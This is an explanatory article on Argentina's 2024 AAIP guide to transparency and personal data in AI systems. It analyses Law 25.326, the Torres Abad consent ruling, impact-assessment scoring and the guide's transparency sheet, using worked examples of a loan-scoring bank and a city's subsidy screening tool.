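# Argentina's 2024 guide to transparency and personal data in responsible AI

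## What is the guide, and what legal force does it have?

In September 2024 Argentina's data protection authority, the Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública (Agency for Access to Public Information, AAIP), published a guide for organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence. The *Guía para entidades públicas y privadas en materia de Transparencia* covers the handling of personal data and the disclosure of information about AI systems, from a system's first design to its daily operation. Its cover is marked "Versión preliminar" (preliminary version).

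The guide is neither a law nor a regulation, and the AAIP cannot penalise anyone just for ignoring it. But much of it restates duties that Argentine organisations have had since 2000 under Law 25.326, the Personal Data Protection Law, and breaches of those duties carry penalties. Readers therefore need some knowledge of the law to tell which recommendations restate legal duties and which are only advice.

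### The agency and its AI programme

Law 27.275 of 2016, on access to public information, created the AAIP as a self-governing agency to make the state disclose what it holds. The AAIP also enforces Law 25.326, which restricts what organisations may do with information about people. Some countries give these two jobs to separate bodies. Congress had planned an autonomous data protection body in 2000, but the president vetoed that part of the law, citing cost. A directorate inside the Ministry of Justice handled data protection until a 2017 decree gave the job to the AAIP.

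This double role explains why the guide covers both transparency and data protection. The agency's directorates for data protection and transparency policy developed it together under a programme that the AAIP set up through Resolution 161/2023, published on 4 September 2023. The programme has three lines of work. The first is an observatory that follows AI regulation in the region and the world. The second, on governance and participation, brings in other public bodies and outside groups, partly to prepare proposals for regulation. The third builds capacity through training, technical help and public awareness campaigns.

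Fernández, a partner at the Buenos Aires law firm Marval, O'Farrell & Mairal, writes in *Argentina's AAIP creates AI transparency and protection of personal data program* that the programme's planned activities already included good-practice guides for public and private bodies. They also included documenting automated decision systems and publishing transparency criteria on a national portal. Fernández counts the programme among Argentina's non-binding rules on AI. Resolution 161/2023 assigned tasks to the agency and placed no new duties on companies.

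### Who and what it covers

The AAIP addresses the guide to developers and suppliers of AI systems, governments, public bodies and companies that use such systems, academic institutions that study them, and civil society organisations that defend citizens' rights. The last two groups may have no AI systems of their own, so the guide is more useful to them as a checklist for judging other people's systems.

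The AAIP treats an AI system as one kind of automated decision system. The simplest kind applies fixed rules to a routine task. An AI system also contains rules and algorithms, but it learns from data through techniques such as machine learning and neural networks, so its performance can change over time. One of the agency's examples is a model that estimates a borrower's credit risk from their financial history. The agency's shortest definition of an AI system is a computer system that acts with some autonomy to reach specific objectives. The AAIP lists this alongside the definitions of UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union's AI Act, without choosing between them.

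The definition fits loan-scoring systems better than systems that generate text or images, although the AAIP asks elsewhere for labels on AI-generated content. The guide's stated subject is automated decision systems in general and AI in particular, so a company gains little by arguing that its scoring software is too simple to count as AI.

The AAIP also discusses inference, the step in which a trained model derives a conclusion from new data. A model might be used to predict someone's politics from the books they buy online, or to determine whether they qualify for a social programme from records held by other agencies. In the first case, the organisation ends up holding information the person never supplied, which makes consent and correction harder to apply.

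The chapter's long and fairly conventional list of risks includes biased results, poor or improperly sourced data, breaches of privacy, weak security (including the re-identification of people in supposedly anonymous data), reuse of data for new purposes, identity fraud with deepfakes, surveillance without consent, and opacity. The AAIP traces bias to four sources: data that over-represent or under-represent a group, the technology itself, the choices of the model's builders, and how others use its output. A separate passage covers neurodata, or recordings of nervous system activity. The chapter cites no Argentine case of harm.

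### Dates and status

Sources differ on when the guide appeared. The AAIP's suggested citation gives June 2024. The guide describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI as due to open for signature on 5 September 2024, so the agency evidently finished writing before then. Digital Policy Alert's *Argentina*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, dates publication to 16 September. Baker McKenzie's *Argentina*, a law firm alert, dates it to 17 September. Beccar Varela's *Normative alert* (2024), from another law firm, says the text went up on the government website on 27 September.

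The last of these dates coincides with a consultation that, according to Digital Policy Alert, ran from 27 September to 30 October 2024. Most likely, the AAIP completed the text in June, released it in mid-September and opened it for comment at the end of that month. According to the tracker's last entry, the agency was processing the responses. The tracker lists no result or final version, so the preliminary text remains the one to cite.

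### The law behind the guide

Argentine data protection starts from Article 43 of the constitution, as amended in 1994. It lets anyone bring a court action, known as habeas data, to learn what a public database, or a private one that supplies reports, holds about them and for what purpose. If the data are false or discriminatory, the person can demand their deletion, correction, updating or confidentiality. The Congreso de la Nación built on this right with Law 25.326, *Protección de los Datos Personales* (2000). The regulations of 2001 extend the phrase about private databases that supply reports to any private database that goes beyond purely personal use, including an ordinary company's customer records.

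Under the basic rules in Article 4, data must be true, relevant and not excessive for the purpose of collection. An organisation must keep them accurate, may not use them for a different or incompatible purpose, and must destroy them once they are no longer necessary. Article 9 also requires the organisation to keep data secure. Article 10 requires everyone who takes part in the processing to keep the data secret, even after their relationship with the database owner has ended.

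Processing is unlawful without the free, express and informed consent of the data subject, the person whom the data describe. Consent must be in writing or an equivalent form. Before collecting anything the controller, the organisation responsible for the database, must state the purpose, the likely recipients, its own identity and address, whether answers are compulsory, what follows from a refusal, and the person's rights. As the Congreso de la Nación passed it, article 5 waives consent in five situations:

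- the data come from sources with unrestricted public access;
- the state collects them to carry out its own functions, or a legal obligation requires their collection;
- they form a list limited to basic facts such as name, identity number, occupation, date of birth and address;
- they arise from a contractual, scientific or professional relationship and are necessary for it;
- they concern certain operations of financial institutions.

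A developer who gathers training data from open websites would presumably rely on the first of these. The developer would then not need consent, but the rules on purpose, accuracy and excessive data would still apply.

The law has stricter rules for sensitive data, which cover racial and ethnic origin, political opinions, religious, philosophical or moral beliefs, union membership, health and sexual life. Nobody has to supply such data, and an organisation may process them only for reasons of general interest that a law authorises, or for statistics and science where nobody can identify the people. Hospitals and health professionals may keep their patients' records. Article 7 also bans databases that store information revealing sensitive data "directa o indirectamente" (directly or indirectly), with an exception for the membership lists of churches, parties and unions. On a plain reading,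 the ban covers a file of political leanings that a model has inferred from people's shopping, although Congress wrote it long before machine learning was in common use.

Articles 21 and 24 require controllers to enter their databases in a public register. Each entry includes the purpose of the database, the nature of the data, how long the controller will keep them and who may receive them. Data subjects can request their own data, free of charge at intervals of six months or more, and the controller must answer within ten calendar days. A controller has five working days to correct, update or delete wrong data. If the controller misses either deadline, the person can bring a habeas data action.

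The penalties are much weaker than the duties. Article 31 allows warnings, suspension, closure or cancellation of a database, and fines of 1,000 to 100,000 pesos. One peso was worth one US dollar when Congress set that range, but by mid-2024 the maximum fine was worth little more than a hundred dollars at the official exchange rate. Within the same range, the AAIP's *Régimen de graduación de las sanciones por infracciones* (2024) caps fines at 80,000 pesos for a minor infringement, 90,000 for a serious one and 100,000 for a very serious one. The scheme took effect on 1 June 2024, according to Beccar Varela's *Data Protection Law and Do Not Call Law* (2024).

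Fines can accumulate where an organisation repeats the same breach, but the total for that conduct may not exceed 500 times the top of the band, which is 50 million pesos for very serious infringements. An organisation that pays within twenty working days owes half the fine. Fines can be very small in practice. In Resolution 177/2024, the AAIP (2024) fined the retailer Electrónica Megatone 50,000 pesos for one serious infringement, under an older classification, and offered the same discount. Very serious infringements can also lead to suspension for up to a year or closure, which probably matter more than fines to a company whose product depends on a database.

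### State reuse of data after Torres Abad

One of the exceptions to consent no longer applies as Congress wrote it. On 30 April 2026 the Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación held in *c/ EN* (2026), which lawyers call Torres Abad after the claimant, that the state cannot dispense with consent merely because it is carrying out its functions.

Carmen Torres Abad, a pensioner, had given her telephone number and email address to ANSES, the social security agency, so that it could process her pension. In 2016 the government approved an agreement for ANSES to share its data with the Secretariat of Public Communication, which wanted to send people information about government action. She sued to stop this use of her details. An appeal court found for her, reading the exceptions as if they covered only defence, public security and the prosecution of crime.

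The Supreme Court reached the same result, but did so by striking down parts of Law 25.326. It found that the appeal court had added words that were not in the law. As written, the law did let ANSES pass on the data. The majority considered this a defect because a public body may act only within its legal powers, so an exception for bodies acting within their powers covers everything the state does. The majority derived the consent rule from articles 19 and 43 of the constitution. It held that an exception is valid only if a formal law creates it, other rights or a legitimate public interest justify it, it is proportionate, and it leaves the substance of the right intact. It then struck down article 5(2)(b), on state functions and legal obligations, and article 11(3)(b) and (c), on transfers of data. Two members of the court dissented solely because they considered the appeal inadmissible,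 and gave no view on consent.

A ministry that wanted to train or run an AI model on another agency's records could previously rely on article 11(3)(c), which let state bodies exchange data directly. It now needs consent, another valid exception or a specific law that passes the court's test. The guide is out of date on this point, since in 2024 the AAIP still listed the exercise of state functions among the grounds for processing without consent. The judgment does not affect article 23, which separately lets the armed forces, police and intelligence bodies process data without consent where their legal missions strictly require it.

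The effect on private organisations is harder to judge. Marval's *Exceptions to Consent Ruled Unconstitutional* reads the decision as limited to the processing and transfer of data between government agencies, and the court's reasoning does concern only the state. But the court declared whole paragraphs invalid, and these also affect private companies. Article 5(2)(b) also covers data that a private company must collect by law, and article 11(3)(b) applied all five exceptions to consent to transfers, including private ones. A cautious company would look for another legal basis before relying on either paragraph. A bill before the lower house of Congress, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *De la cesion de datos personales en la orbita estatal* (2026), would amend Law 25.326 on transfers within the state and on impact assessments.

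### Three layers of force

The guide makes three kinds of recommendations. Some restate the law. Others give the AAIP's interpretation of it, based mainly on criteria the agency approved in Resolution 4/2019. The rest are good practices that organisations can choose whether to adopt.

| Recommendation | Basis | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain informed consent or rely on a valid exception | Law 25.326, articles 5 and 6 | Legal duty |
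| Register databases that feed an AI system | Law 25.326, articles 3, 21 and 24 | Legal duty |
| Destroy data that are no longer needed | Law 25.326, article 4 | Legal duty |
| Treat biometric data as sensitive when they uniquely identify a person and could expose them to discrimination | AAIP criteria of 2019 | Agency's reading |
| Explain, on request, the logic of an automated decision that significantly harms someone | AAIP criteria of 2019 | Agency's reading |
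| Carry out an impact assessment before building the system | International standards and earlier AAIP guidance | Good practice |
| Appoint a data protection officer | International standards | Good practice |
| Publish an ethical commitment and a transparency sheet | The guide itself | Good practice |

The middle layer is the AAIP's interpretation of the statute. A court could read the statute differently, but an organisation that ignores the AAIP's interpretation risks a fine, because the AAIP both investigates complaints and imposes the fines.

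The guide's wording does little to separate legal duties from recommendations. The AAIP uses "deben" or "debe" (must) both for registering databases, which is a legal duty, and for promoting algorithmic transparency, which is not one for a private company. It describes minimisation, which it presents as a principle of Law 25.326, as collecting only what is strictly necessary, but article 4 sets a looser test, forbidding data that are "excessive". A footnote explains this mixture by listing the sources of the criteria, which are Law 25.326, a bill then before Congress, Convention 108+ (a Council of Europe treaty not yet in force) and, for public bodies, Law 27.275. The AAIP is clearer in the main text, where it offers the criteria as suggestions for organisations to apply flexibly, according to their context and structure.

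Good practice can still have some legal effect. When the AAIP sets a penalty, it considers, among other factors, whether the offender has demonstrably adopted corrective measures and internal procedures capable of reducing harm. After a security incident, preventive measures and cooperation also count in the offender's favour. A company that had followed the guide and kept records would have evidence to present, though with fines this low the incentive is modest.

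The AAIP could have chosen a stronger instrument. Article 29(1)(b) of Law 25.326 empowers it to issue rules for the activities the law covers, and it used that power in November 2026. The AAIP's *Resolución 188/2026* (2026), signed on 20 November and published in the official gazette five days later, approves model contract clauses for sending personal data abroad. A Council of Europe committee drafted the clauses, with the AAIP taking part. Their three modules cover transfers between controllers, from a controller to a processor (a firm that handles data on its behalf), and between processors. The clauses put into practice article 12 of the law, which forbids transfers to countries without adequate protection.

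The guide has no resolution number and cites no rule-making power. A hospital that sends patient records to an AI supplier in a country without adequate protection breaks the law unless it has a recognised safeguard, such as the approved clauses, or an exception applies. But the same hospital breaks no rule if it skips the impact assessment that the guide recommends. The AAIP could turn parts of the guide into a resolution. It could base rules on security measures or the content of privacy notices on a clear article of the law. A general duty to carry out impact assessments would be harder to defend in a resolution, because Law 25.326 contains no such duty.

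## How should personal data be handled at each stage of an AI system's life?

The AAIP divides an AI system's life into four stages, adapted from the OECD's: design, verification and validation, implementation, and operation and maintenance. Most of the data protection work falls in the design stage, when a team can still change its plans easily.

Under the principle of demonstrated responsibility (*responsabilidad proactiva y demostrada*), an organisation must follow the data protection rules at every stage and be able to prove it. Law 25.326 does not contain this principle. The AAIP took it from foreign practice and from its own 2023 bill to replace the law. The Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Mensaje* (2023), which accompanied the bill to Congress, lists the EU's General Data Protection Regulation among the standards that informed the bill.

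A hypothetical bank wants a model that scores applicants for personal loans. It plans to train the model on ten years of its own loan files, reports from a credit bureau and customers' card purchases.

### Design

The law requires a lawful basis for every kind of data in the system. For the loan files, the contract exception to the consent requirement is a poor fit because it covers only data necessary for the contract, and the bank can manage an old loan without training a model on it. The exception for financial institutions' operations fits better. Using the files to score new applicants is also close to the purpose for which the bank collected them, while using them to target advertising would be harder to defend.

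Article 26 of the law, as the Congreso de la Nación passed it, allows credit bureaus to handle only financial data that bear on a person's solvency. They may keep records of arrears for five years, or two once the debtor has paid, so the bank cannot buy a report covering ten years of missed payments.

Card purchases are the main problem because payments to a clinic, a church or a political party can reveal sensitive data. Article 7 of the data protection law bans databases that reveal such data, even indirectly. The AAIP advises excluding all unnecessary sensitive data, which is a weaker standard than the law's. A bank may not use health data just because they improve its predictions.

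The duty to register databases also restricts later changes. Article 21 forbids holding kinds of data not declared in the register, so the bank must update its entry before its developers add a new kind. The AAIP recommends setting a retention period at the design stage, pointing to the more detailed rules in foreign laws, but a controller already has to choose one to register properly.

The AAIP's claim that minimisation is a principle of Law 25.326 is partly right. The word does not appear in the law, and the AAIP has not used it consistently. In 2020 it and its Uruguayan counterpart defined minimisation as the duty to destroy data that a controller no longer needs, whereas the 2024 guide applies the word to collection. Others in Argentina also treat minimisation as an established principle, as DataGenero does in *Tratamiento de datos personales y sensibles para organizaciones* (2025).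 If the bank's model would work as well with 25 variables as with 40, the AAIP advises using 25, but Article 4 would probably allow all 40 if each was relevant and the total was not excessive.

Privacy by design and by default come from foreign practice. The AAIP asks teams to build data protection into a system from the start and to choose the most protective option at every level. Security, by contrast, is a legal duty. Article 9 requires the necessary technical and organisational measures and bans storing personal data in systems that lack them, but it does not list the measures. The AAIP's list for the design stage includes encryption, access control, backups, anonymisation, and protocols for incidents and for destroying data. For more detail, it refers readers to Resolution 47/2018 on security measures for computerised data. The AAIP did not write that resolution for AI and presents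 the measures as recommendations, but a company that ignored them would struggle to show that it had met article 9.

### The impact assessment and its risk matrix

The AAIP recommends an impact assessment for organisations that process large volumes of data, handle sensitive data or profile people by automated or partly automated means. The recommendation covers start-ups and public bodies, and it clearly applies to the bank.

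The method comes from a joint guide that Argentina and Uruguay issued on 28 January 2020, according to Beccar Varela's *Data Protection Impact Assessment Guideline* (2020). Uruguayan law, unlike Argentine law, already required data protection impact assessments, according to Fernández and Pesce in *Argentina and Uruguay publish 'Data Protection Impact Assessment Guidelines'*. The Autoridades de Control de Uruguay y Argentina's *Guía de Evaluación de Impacto en la Protección de Datos* obscures this difference by presenting an assessment as a matter of legal compliance wherever a project carries significant risks.

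The joint method has six phases. The organisation chooses who will take part, identifies the laws that apply and decides whether it needs a full assessment. If it does, it maps the data from collection to deletion, scores the risks at each step and draws up a plan to reduce them. The two authorities also suggest consulting the people the project might harm and publishing the final report, but they accept that commercial secrecy may limit both.

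A risk score combines the probability of a problem and the harm it would do. The AAIP describes a four-level scale (low, medium, high and critical) and a matrix with three zones: risks that need treatment, those to watch, and those that are not significant. Its examples of high impact include lasting financial difficulties, losing a job and serious psychological harm.

The sources disagree on how to combine the two numbers. The AAIP's figure has a plus sign, slides from the Gobierno de Uruguay multiply them, and the 2020 text describes a formula that gives impact more weight than probability. The choice matters because of the thresholds in the joint guide. A score above 7 is red and requires a treatment plan, while a score from 3 to 6 requires evidence that existing controls work. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, addition can produce a red score only when both are critical. Multiplication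 fits the thresholds much better, so the bank's illustrative ratings use it:

| Risk | First design (probability × impact) | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses a loan because of a wrong or outdated debt record | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The model marks down people from poorer districts through their postcodes | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The model infers illness from card purchases | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
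| An intruder steals the training data | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

With addition, the first design would have no red scores at all.

The AAIP advises that an organisation should probably drop and redesign a project that comes out as high risk. Under the 2020 guide, the organisation instead names a control, a person responsible and a deadline for each red risk, and abandons the project only if it cannot reduce the risk. In this case, both approaches lead the bank to remove card purchases and postcodes from the model and to let applicants check a debt record before it refuses them. The bank must still show that the controls behind the remaining scores of 6 work, for instance by counting how many wrong records it catches.

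These scores are judgements, and the joint guide lets each organisation design its own scale, so a bank could avoid a red rating if it wanted to. A low score also does not make unlawful data lawful, so the bank would have to remove the purchases that reveal illness even if it had rated that risk at 1.

### Verification and validation

In the second stage, the team tests the system. The AAIP recommends that the team record tests for performance, security and bias, and fix any weaknesses before launch. Part of this is based on law, since article 9 requires security measures that can detect when information is misdirected, and the law also requires accurate data. The AAIP added the rest.

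The guide, from Argentina's Agency for Access to Public Information (AAIP), recommends keeping separate data for training, validation and testing. A model can score well on the records it was trained on by fitting their quirks, so only new records show how well it will do on new cases. For example, a bank building a model to assess loan applicants might train it on loans made up to 2023, adjust it using loans from 2024 and keep those from 2025 for a final test. The AAIP also recommends recording where each dataset came from, auditing it, and documenting how the team resolved any quality problems.

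For the bias check, the bank could compare refusals and errors between men and women, or between districts. To compare districts, it would need to keep postcodes for the test even though the model no longer uses them. Testing for ethnic bias is harder because article 7 allows statistical work with data on ethnic origin only when nobody can identify the people. The bank would need an anonymised dataset, so Argentine law limits this testing more than the AAIP's advice suggests.

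The AAIP also suggests moving towards real data in steps, starting with representative anonymised data, then using pseudonymised data (with names replaced by codes), and then real data in a controlled environment. Its scheme also includes generating synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, and validation with real data. The law does not require this sequence, but it treats the steps differently. Pseudonymised records still concern an identifiable person, because someone at the bank holds the key, while properly anonymised records no longer do. The Gobierno de Argentina's *Proyecto de Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2023), an early draft of the bill, expressly covered pseudonymised data.

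### Implementation

The AAIP suggests a pilot before full deployment. The law doesn't require one, but people who apply for a loan during the pilot have the same rights as later customers. At full deployment the system leaves the controlled environment and runs on real data without pseudonyms, so the AAIP puts more weight on monitoring, incident detection and retraining. The bank also needs a privacy policy by this point.

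Many organisations will run the system on a supplier's servers. The AAIP advises them to check, before signing, what the supplier offers in security, audits and tracing who did what. When the contract ends, the supplier should return the data or guarantee their deletion. The AAIP's advice is meant for public bodies, but article 25 of the law is stricter and also binds private companies. Under that article, a supplier may use the data only for the purpose in the contract and may not pass them to anyone else, even for storage. It must destroy the data when the work is done, unless the client expressly authorises it to keep them and further work is likely, in which case it may keep them for up to two years. Under the regulations, the contract must also require the supplier to follow the client's instructions and meet the security duties of article 9.

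This is awkward for AI services, because a cloud company that stores the bank's files with a subcontractor seems to break article 25, at least on a literal reading. So does a supplier that uses the files to improve its own products, unless the contract includes that purpose. If it does, the bank would need a legal basis for that use.

### Operation and maintenance

A model can go out of date while it is in use. After a year of high inflation, for example, an income recorded in the bank's training data buys less than it did. The AAIP recommends continuous monitoring, internal and external audits, and a new impact assessment, usually every year. It also calls a data protection officer crucial at this stage for systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes of personal data, because someone has to keep track of suppliers, transfers abroad and staff training. Law 25.326 does not require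 a data protection officer or any of the other recommended measures.

The law also does not require organisations to report data breaches. The AAIP nevertheless advises them to report security and ethical incidents to the competent authority, which for a bank could mean a financial regulator as well as the AAIP. It uses "ethical incident" to mean harm from causes such as human error, deliberate misuse or an attack. It again refers organisations to Resolution 47/2018 for how to respond, which has a model for detecting, assessing and containing an incident, escalating it within the organisation and correcting the systems involved.

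The AAIP also asks organisations to review their retention periods, since a change to the system may change its purpose. The regulations require a controller to delete data that no longer serve their purpose, even if nobody has requested it. The bank could keep old loan files for as long as it needs them to defend itself in a dispute or satisfy a regulator, but the possibility of retraining the system on them one day is a weak reason to keep them.

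### Training data scraped from the web

Many developers train models on material scraped (copied by software) from websites. The exception to consent for public sources seems to cover a page that anyone can open, but the case is weaker for a profile that only logged-in members can see.

The AAIP gives developers little guidance on scraping publicly accessible personal data. It warns that scraping can lead to fraud, phishing and data theft, but its summary of the exceptions to consent does not mention public sources. It evidently does not think that anyone may freely take public data, since it also cites a joint statement it signed in August 2023 with authorities from other countries, under which social media companies must protect such data from unlawful scraping.

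Even where the exception applies, the law's other rules still limit the developer. If someone posted a photograph for friends, training a model on it may be an incompatible use. Article 4 also forbids unfair collection. Article 6 requires controllers to inform people before collecting their data and has no exception for public sources. A developer could argue that this article assumes direct contact, since it refers to a questionnaire.

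Article 7 is the most serious obstacle. Any large collection of web text will include information about people's politics, religion and health, and the exception for public sources does not cover sensitive data. A developer might argue that raw text is not a database, because the law defines a database as an organised set of personal data. That could answer the ban on databases that reveal sensitive data, but not the separate rule against collecting such data. On a literal reading, nobody can lawfully scrape the open web at scale without filtering out sensitive data, and no filter catches all of it. The bank should not collect applicants' social media posts.

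Under European law, whether the data were public is one of several factors in what people can reasonably expect, according to the EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities. Argentina's exception applies without weighing other factors, and it is more generous to developers on consent.

Recent commentary in Argentina has mostly called for tighter rules. Ciberseguridad Latam's 2025 opinion piece *Protección de datos y leyes desactualizadas* praised an Irish decision to suspend X's use of personal data to train its Grok model and urged Argentina to follow. JURIST's *Why Argentina's Pioneering Privacy Law Is Now Playing Defense Against AI*, a December 2025 commentary by a Buenos Aires lawyer and a Boston lawyer, argues that generative AI often reuses data beyond the original consent and so violates the rules on consent and purpose. It does not discuss the exception for public sources,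 which a developer would raise first in reply.

### Deleting data from a trained model

If a customer repays her loan, closes her account and asks the bank to delete her data, the bank has five working days to do so under article 16. It may refuse if another law requires it to keep the records, or if deletion could harm the rights or legitimate interests of others. If neither applies, it can easily remove her from the customer database and the training data. Removing her data from the trained model is harder, because training adjusted the model's internal numbers to fit many thousands of records at once, and no part of the model corresponds to hers.

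The AAIP affirms the right to deletion but gives no method for deleting data from a trained model. Under the regulations, withdrawing consent has no retroactive effect, so training that was lawful at the time stays lawful, though this does not help a developer who never had a valid basis for using the data. A scoring model that contains only general weights also arguably holds no information about an identifiable person. But a standard set by the Argentine and Uruguayan authorities in 2020 requires a controller to check that no trace of the data remains in the system, including in backups. Taken strictly, that would extend to a language model that can reproduce someone's telephone number.

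The cost of retraining also affects how a developer can respond to a deletion request. The bank can delete the customer's record now and leave it out the next time it retrains its model. If it has kept the provenance records that the AAIP recommends, it will know which datasets to check. Retraining a large language model for each request would cost far too much, so its developer can instead block certain outputs or try techniques that approximate removing the data from the model, but neither guarantees that the data are gone.

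The two lawyers writing for JURIST suggest that a person could bring a habeas data action over how a generative AI platform stores their information. They also warn that, because these systems are opaque, such rights are hard to protect without further guidance from regulators. They do not say what a judge could order a developer to do to the model itself.

The same gap affects contracts with suppliers. Article 25 requires a supplier to destroy the bank's data when the work ends, but does not mention any model the supplier has trained on that data. Until the AAIP or a court settles the point, the bank should state in the contract who keeps the model and what they may do with it.

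## What should people be told about an AI system, and how can they challenge it?

The AAIP asks organisations to publish a lot about their AI systems, but nearly all of it describes a system as a whole. Someone turned down by an AI system at a bank or ministry wants to know why they were refused and who can reverse that particular decision. Argentine law partly addresses those questions, but the guide leaves out one of the stronger provisions.

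### Transparency as a process and as a result

The AAIP uses "transparency" in two senses. As a process, it is the set of strategies, practices and procedures an organisation uses to make information available to the public and the authorities. As a result, it means that outsiders can see the organisation's aims, how it manages its resources, what it does and what it achieves. An organisation can have the first without the second. For example, a ministry could publish every document on a checklist but write them in language that only its engineers understand.

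Algorithmic transparency means giving users and the public information they can understand about how a system works. The AAIP also expects the supplier or developer to offer a way to question particular results. This depends on explainability, which means the organisation can explain clearly how a model reached a specific prediction or decision. It also depends on traceability and auditability, which the AAIP treats together. The team should record and check where the data came from, whether the sources were valid, what it did to reduce risks, and who took each decision.

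The AAIP concedes that some models are so complex that explaining a particular recommendation is almost impossible. It does not tell organisations to avoid such models when people's rights are at stake. Traceability is easier because it depends on record keeping. A bank that cannot explain why its neural network rejected a customer can still show which data the network used and who approved it, although these records help an auditor more than the customer.

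### What organisations should disclose

Before launch, during verification and validation, the AAIP suggests publishing an ethical commitment (*acta de compromiso ético*), in which the development team accepts responsibility for minimum ethical standards. The document should name the people in four roles:

- the authority who decided to use the system;
- the person who validates the data;
- the person who monitors the system's behaviour manually;
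- the person who answers questions and complaints and responds to incidents.

The names are probably the most useful part, because almost any organisation would sign a general promise to behave ethically, but a named person is harder to avoid when something goes wrong.

The AAIP wants a plainly written privacy policy that covers the purposes of the processing, the data collected, people's rights, retention periods, security, registration of the database, transfers to others and abroad, and how to complain to the AAIP. Article 6 of Law 25.326 already requires some of this, but not the retention periods or security measures. The AAIP also calls the policy the natural place to obtain consent, but consent must be free and express, so an organisation cannot infer it just from having posted the policy on its website.

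The AAIP says that "en todos los casos" (in all cases) organisations need to label AI-produced results and decisions before launch, for example with watermarks on images. Elsewhere, the guide recommends this only where appropriate. The labels are meant to notify users and protect copyright, although a label does not settle who owns an image. Labelling decisions matters more to most people than watermarking images, because it would put a notice on a letter refusing a loan. The AAIP sets no technical standard for labels and does not say how much human editing would make one unnecessary.

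Once the system is running, the organisation should announce new versions and updates to the public, and to the relevant authority where appropriate. A person who challenges a decision needs to know whether the organisation has changed the model since. Keeping old versions or their descriptions available would make such a challenge easier, but the AAIP does not ask organisations to do this.

The AAIP says that channels for questions and complaints are fundamental. Staff should reply on time, in language that people without AI expertise can understand, and the organisation should document its procedure so that it can prove it acted diligently. The AAIP also suggests offering a human contact for people who lack the necessary devices or services, or who prefer to deal with a person. At most, this would give people a right to talk to an employee, who need not have the power to change the decision.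 The AAIP sets no deadline for replies.

### The transparency sheet

The transparency sheet (*ficha de transparencia*) collects many of these disclosures in 19 items. The AAIP based the sheet on work by the Alianza para la Transparencia Algorítmica, a Latin American alliance of public bodies, academics and civil society groups that includes the AAIP.

Suppose that a city pays a monthly rent subsidy to poor households and buys a tool to find applicants with undeclared income. The model gives each application a score from 0 to 100 for the probability that the household earns more than the limit. The tool marks scores above 70 for rejection, and an officer signs the rejections in batches. The city might complete the sheet like this:

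| Group | Item | The city's entry |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1. Name of the system | Rent Support Screener |
| General | 2. Organisation that uses it | Department of Social Development |
| General | 3. Aim and problem it addresses | Finding undeclared income among 30,000 applications a year |
| General | 4. Functions, operation and outputs | Estimates whether income exceeds the limit and marks likely cases for rejection |
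| General | 5. Benefits, rights or sanctions affected | Monthly rent subsidy |
| General | 6. Means of challenge or complaint | Written appeal to the department |
| General | 7. Human supervision | An officer signs every rejection |
| General | 8. Person responsible for implementation | Name, telephone number and email of the benefits director |
| General | 9. Supplier or developer | Name and address of a private software company |
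| Technology | 10. AI technology | Machine learning model trained on past applications |
| Technology | 11. Risk level | High |
| Technology | 12. Types of input data | Declared income, household size, jobs, property and vehicles |
| Technology | 13. Types of output data | Score from 0 to 100 |
| Technology | 14. Sources of the data | Application form, city registers, national social security records |
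| Technology | 15. Type of server | External supplier, abroad |
| Interaction | 16. Whether the system interacts with the public | Yes, through an online application assistant |
| Interaction | 17. Notice that a machine is answering, and any human alternative | Notice on the first screen; staff at the department's offices |
| Interaction | 18. Channels for communication and complaint | Web form, telephone line and office counter |
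| Interaction | 19. Label on AI products | Notice on the rejection letter |

Some items leave the city a lot of discretion. The AAIP does not say whether to rate the risk level using the matrix from its impact assessment method or the four levels of the EU's AI Act. It describes both, and a system could rank differently on each. The entry on human supervision is accurate, but it does not mention that the officer signs dozens of rejections at a time.

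Ana, who sells food from a stall, applies for the subsidy. The tool gives her a score of 82, and the city rejects her. The cause is a vehicle register that still lists a van she sold two years ago.

Ana can learn from the sheet that a model assessed her using vehicle records, which company supplied the model and where to appeal. The sheet also shows that the city used national social security records. Since the Torres Abad judgment limited such sharing between public bodies, she could ask what legal basis the city had. The entry on servers might lead her to ask the same about sending her data abroad.

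She cannot learn her score, the cut-off of 70, or that the van raised her score. The sheet also would not help her show that the tool treats street vendors unfairly, because it has no item for error rates, the results of bias tests or the impact assessment. It has no item for a date or version number, despite the AAIP's advice on announcing updates. A city could add all of these. It might reasonably keep some details of its fraud checks private, but an overall error rate would help a dishonest applicant very little.

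The sheet is more useful to a journalist or campaign group comparing systems across several cities than to a single applicant, who can use it mainly to work out what to ask next.

### Asking the state for more

A company can ignore the transparency sheet without breaking any law, but public bodies have wider duties. Law 27.275 gives any person or organisation the right to request information from the national public sector and to complain to the AAIP if a body does not comply. Under the law's principle of maximum disclosure, everything a public body holds should be accessible to everyone, subject to exceptions. The person asking does not need to be a user of the system, so a researcher could request documents about an algorithm that has never made a decision about her.

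Law 27.275 doesn't cover Ana's city because the city is not part of the national public sector. She would need to use local rules on access to information. If a national agency ran the same tool, the law would apply to the agency, but not directly to an ordinary company that supplied the tool.

The government narrowed the right in September 2024, the month in which the guide appeared. The Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Decreto 780/2024* (2024) amended the law's regulations and took effect on 2 September. According to its recitals, it clarified that public information concerns state activity, and kept officials' domestic lives out of reach. It also wrote into the regulations some criteria that the AAIP itself had approved in April. Several of its provisions could affect requests about AI:

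- Preparatory deliberations, working papers and the preliminary examination of a matter are not public documents. An agency could use this to withhold early bias tests or a draft impact assessment.
- Information is not public if it contains private data that private people or companies generated or held, outside the public body's own activity. The same provision refers to the absence of a public interest, in wording that is hard to follow.
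- One exception covers information whose disclosure could "directa o indirectamente" (directly or indirectly) cause harm. An agency might argue that publishing its fraud criteria would help people to cheat.
- If the information is already on an official website, a link is a sufficient answer. A published transparency sheet could therefore satisfy a request for the facts in it, but not a request for error rates.

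The decree also allows an agency to rely on commercial secrecy only if the information is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable measures to keep it secret. A supplier's source code would often meet these conditions, but the average error rate of a benefits tool is much less likely to, especially if the agency calculated it. The text refers to harm to the public body's competitiveness or interests, so read literally, it requires an agency to show more than harm to its supplier. The agency might argue that disclosure would expose it to a breach of contract claim.

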